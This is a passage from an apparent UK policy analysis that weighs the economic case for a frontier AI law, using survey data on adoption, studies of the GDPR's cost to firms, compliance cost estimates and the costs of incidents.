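| Unclear or uncertain regulation | 28% |
| Cost | 23% |
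| Ethical concerns | 22% |

Regulation and ethics matter more than this ranking suggests. About a fifth of all firms called unclear regulation a significant barrier, or 72% of those that mentioned it. Firms that planned to adopt AI mentioned it more often, at 43%. But in 100 longer interviews, most businesses told DSIT that their doubts about trust had not stopped or delayed them.

AI use has grown quickly without a frontier AI law, although the committee claims that AI will not spread through the economy if people don't trust it. The Office for National Statistics found that AI use among businesses with at least ten employees rose from about 12% in late 2023 to 35% in June 2026. In the latest survey, 41% reported no barriers, and businesses cited regulation less often than expertise or cost. The survey leaves out finance, where AI is common and rules are strict. It also ended just before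 the summer's incidents, so it can't show whether the incidents put anyone off.

Trust may affect how deeply firms use AI more than whether they try it. Only 10% of the businesses using AI told the ONS that they used it extensively. Blair McDougall, then a business minister, told the Business and Trade Committee in July that adoption was "quite widespread but quite shallow" and that people weren't sure how far they wanted to go. A manager might let a chatbot draft an advert but hesitate to let an agent pay suppliers.

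Regulation can help the economy through trust only if it makes people trust AI more. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of the British public said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. In *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,774 adults, respondents chose safety over economic opportunity in all six policy choices. These answers are good evidence of what voters want, but they don't show that anyone would use AI more if Parliament passed a law.

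Only one of these studies was designed to test whether rules cause trust. Bauer and colleagues surveyed the same people in Germany before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, and told a randomly chosen group about the new law. Neither the survey nor the experiment showed that the GDPR had increased trust in organisations that collect data. However, the study covered one law in one country, and people may need years to notice that a law is working.

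The trust argument also supports a broad law better than a narrow one. The 38% in the Ipsos survey distrusted the content AI produces, and a law to stop frontier models from helping with biological weapons would not stop a chatbot from getting a tax rule wrong.

Moving liability back to developers, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants, might raise adoption without changing public opinion. A small firm may sensibly decline a product it can't inspect but could be sued over. If the developer carried more of that risk, the firm might buy, though the developer would probably charge more.

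### Whether certainty brings investment

Uncertainty about government policy can greatly reduce investment. *The Impact of Brexit on UK Firms* (Bloom and colleagues, 2019) estimated that the expectation of Brexit had cut business investment by about 11% over the three years after the referendum. The estimate is fairly good evidence of causation because it compares firms that were more and less exposed to the European Union. But Brexit left those firms unsure of the terms on which they could trade with their biggest market, and the contents of an AI bill matter far less to most of them.

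Many British firms want help understanding the law. In the UK government's *AI Barometer Part 2*, which summarises a 2021 business survey, 70% of firms using data-driven technology wanted more legal guidance on what they could do with data. More than two-thirds would have welcomed free or subsidised legal help with interpreting the rules. Regulators could provide much of this support without a new Act.

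Ministers could also provide certainty by ruling out a law, so the need for certainty is a weak argument for passing one. Since 2024, governments have promised a bill and then postponed it, which creates more uncertainty than either passing a law or ruling one out. A "skeleton" Act would not end the uncertainty, because companies would still have to wait for the secondary legislation.

Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee in July that the government's AI growth zones, where it speeds up planning and power connections for data centres, had attracted more than £28 billion of private money. These investors did not insist on a frontier AI law, but the total doesn't show whether they would have invested more or less with one.

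### Testing as a British export

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also thinks Britain could lead the world in exporting AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems. It cites oral evidence for this and doesn't estimate the size of the market.

The technology department's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in Britain, of which 84 specialised in it. It estimated that the market, which already added just over £1 billion a year to the economy, could grow to £6.5 billion by 2035 if the government removed barriers to it. That would require growth of about 18% a year. The industry would be useful, but £6.5 billion is less than 2% of the committee's £400 billion.

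Some of that money would also be a cost to other British companies. If the law requires a British company to buy a £50,000 audit, the auditor's income rises by £50,000 and the company's profits fall by the same amount. The audit makes the country richer only if it prevents a loss or persuades a customer to buy. Exports are different because foreigners pay for them, but the £1 billion estimate also includes domestic sales.

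A narrow law would create little work for these firms, since only a few frontier developers would need testing and AISI would do much of it. A broad law would bring them thousands of customers. The Tony Blair Institute suggested that the government support the industry with advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product once it has been developed. Ministers could do this without legislation.

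### What data protection law did to firms

The evidence that regulation can harm firms is much stronger than the evidence that it helps them, mainly because economists have studied the GDPR closely. The regulation took effect across the EU, including Britain, on a single date, so economists could compare European firms with similar American ones before and after that date.

In a 2018 working paper, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital (investment in young companies) in Europe and America after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect. They found that European technology firms had about 18% fewer deals a week than if they had followed the American trend, and that the average deal raised about 40% less. The paper covered only the law's first months, when investors may have been waiting to see how strict regulators would be.

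Using records from a large cloud computing company, Demirer and colleagues (2024) found that two years after the GDPR took effect, European firms were storing 26% less data and doing 15% less processing than comparable American firms. They calculated that the law had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data. This is directly relevant to AI, which depends on data.

Frey and Presidente (2022) compared firms around the world by how much they sold to Europe. The GDPR reduced the profits of exposed firms by about 8% and their sales by about 2%. Small technology companies did worse than average, and there was no significant effect on the largest ones.

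Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found more evidence that big companies gained at the expense of small ones. A week after the law took effect, websites were sharing their European visitors' data with 15% fewer outside technology suppliers. They tended to drop the smaller suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated.

Janssen and colleagues (2022) reported the most dramatic result, with about a third of the apps in Google's store disappearing after the GDPR and the rate of new launches halving. Their study is weaker evidence that the GDPR caused these changes, because the law affected apps everywhere, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

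These studies measure what the GDPR cost firms, but not the value of the privacy it gave people. They are still far better evidence than surveys in which companies complain about regulation, such as the one behind ITPro's *Most UK businesses say data regulations are stifling AI innovation*. They are also evidence against the claim that rules always help growth.

This evidence is most relevant to broad laws, however. The GDPR applies to almost every organisation that holds personal data, from Google to a dentist. A narrow frontier bill would apply to perhaps ten developers and exempt the small firms that the GDPR hurt most. It could still discourage a growing company from crossing the threshold. French employment rules that begin at 50 workers, for example, have left France with an unusually large number of firms employing 49. But a start-up would have to grow a great deal to reach a threshold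 of $1 billion a year in AI spending.

### What a narrow law and a broad law would cost

New York's RAISE Act is one of the few frontier AI laws with a published estimate of the compliance burden. In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours less regulation, used several AI models to estimate how many hours a developer would need to comply with an early version of the bill. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. The method is crude, but even the highest estimate is less than a year's work for two full-time employees. California's SB 53 requires similar documents, so its paperwork probably takes about as long.

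At £150 an hour, the highest answer comes to about £420,000 for each developer, or £4.2 million for ten. Testing would cost more. If testing, giving AISI access and writing reports cost each developer £10 million a year, over twenty times as much, the total for ten would be £100 million, and American companies would pay most of it. They might pass some of it on, but they would spread it among customers worldwide.

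British firms would pay most of the cost of a broad law. In 2021 the European Commission estimated the cost of its AI Act for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. The supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 meeting the requirements and up to €7,500 more having compliance verified, and the user would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. A supplier without a quality management system, the set of procedures a firm uses to check its own work, would need €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. A large software company could easily absorb that cost, but it could ruin a firm with six employees.

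Estimates of the AI Act's total cost vary widely. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated that it would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost a fifth. Researchers at CEPS, some of whom had worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that the think tank had misused their figures. They said it had applied the highest compliance cost to all AI spending, although most systems would not be high-risk and many firms already did some of what the law required. Their objection is convincing, but both sides were forecasting the effects of a draft law.

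The scope of a law can greatly affect its cost to businesses. In 2024 California's privacy regulator estimated that proposed rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits would cost about 52,000 businesses a total of $3.5 billion in the first year. After narrowing the rules in 2025, it lowered its estimate to about $1.2 billion.

Even a light duty becomes expensive when it applies to every business that uses AI. Britain has roughly 270,000 businesses with ten or more employees, and about 95,000 of them use AI, based on the ONS figure. If each of those 95,000 had to appoint an AI officer, as Lord Holmes's bill would require, and that person spent one day a month on the job at £300 a day, the cost would be about £340 million a year.

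| Law | Who would pay | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, early version | A few frontier developers | 1,070 to 2,810 hours each in the first year | AI models' reading of the bill |
| Narrow British law | About ten developers | £100 million a year | Assumes £10 million each |
| AI officers in Britain | About 95,000 firms | £340 million a year | Assumes one day a month |
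| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Every supplier and user | €9,000 to €14,500 per system for the supplier, plus €5,000 to €8,000 a year for the user | Commission forecast from 2021 |
| California's privacy rules | About 52,000 businesses | $3.5 billion in the first year, cut to $1.2 billion | Regulator's forecasts |

The cost of compliance is therefore a serious argument against a careless broad law, but a weak one against a narrow law. At £6 billion for each point of adoption, £100 million in compliance costs equals about a sixtieth of a point. A narrow law would do real economic damage only if it delayed the arrival of models in Britain or kept them out altogether.

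Delaying AI releases could be expensive. At the top of the OECD range, AI adds about £38 billion to annual output every year, so delaying all of those gains by one month would leave output about £3 billion a year lower. This is a plausible upper limit on those figures, because firms would keep using the previous model while they waited. A reporting duty wouldn't delay releases, but a compulsory three-month wait before each one might cost the country far more than the testing itself.

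### What an incident costs

A cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 stopped production for weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent body that grades such events, estimated that it cost the British economy £1.9 billion, spread over more than 5,000 organisations. Research for the government that year estimated that cyberattacks cost Britain £14.7 billion annually. These figures cover attacks of all kinds, so they show what a bad AI incident might cost rather than what AI has cost so far.

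A law costing £100 million a year would pay for itself if it prevented one attack as costly as the cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover every nineteen years. British output fell by about 10% in 2020, during the Covid pandemic, which would be £290 billion today. If an engineered pandemic did as much economic damage, the law would be worth its cost if it reduced the yearly chance of one by 1 in 2,900, even without counting the lives saved.

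None of the evidence shows whether a narrow law would reduce the danger by that much. Incident reports would probably help defenders against cyberattacks. For pandemics, the calculation depends almost entirely on a probability that experts dispute, and someone who thinks AI adds nothing to the danger will conclude that the law wastes £100 million. The same calculation could justify almost any rule if the imagined disaster is big enough, which is a good reason to distrust it when the rule is expensive.

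A disaster can also turn the public against a technology. The Tony Blair Institute warns of a "Fukushima moment" for AI, referring to the 2011 nuclear accident in Japan that led Germany to close its nuclear power stations. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha calculated in a 2019 working paper that the closures were costing Germany about $12 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by pollution from the coal and gas power stations that replaced them. If an AI disaster left AI adoption in Britain five percentage points lower in 2034, the country would lose about £30 billion a year in output, on top of the damage from the disaster itself.
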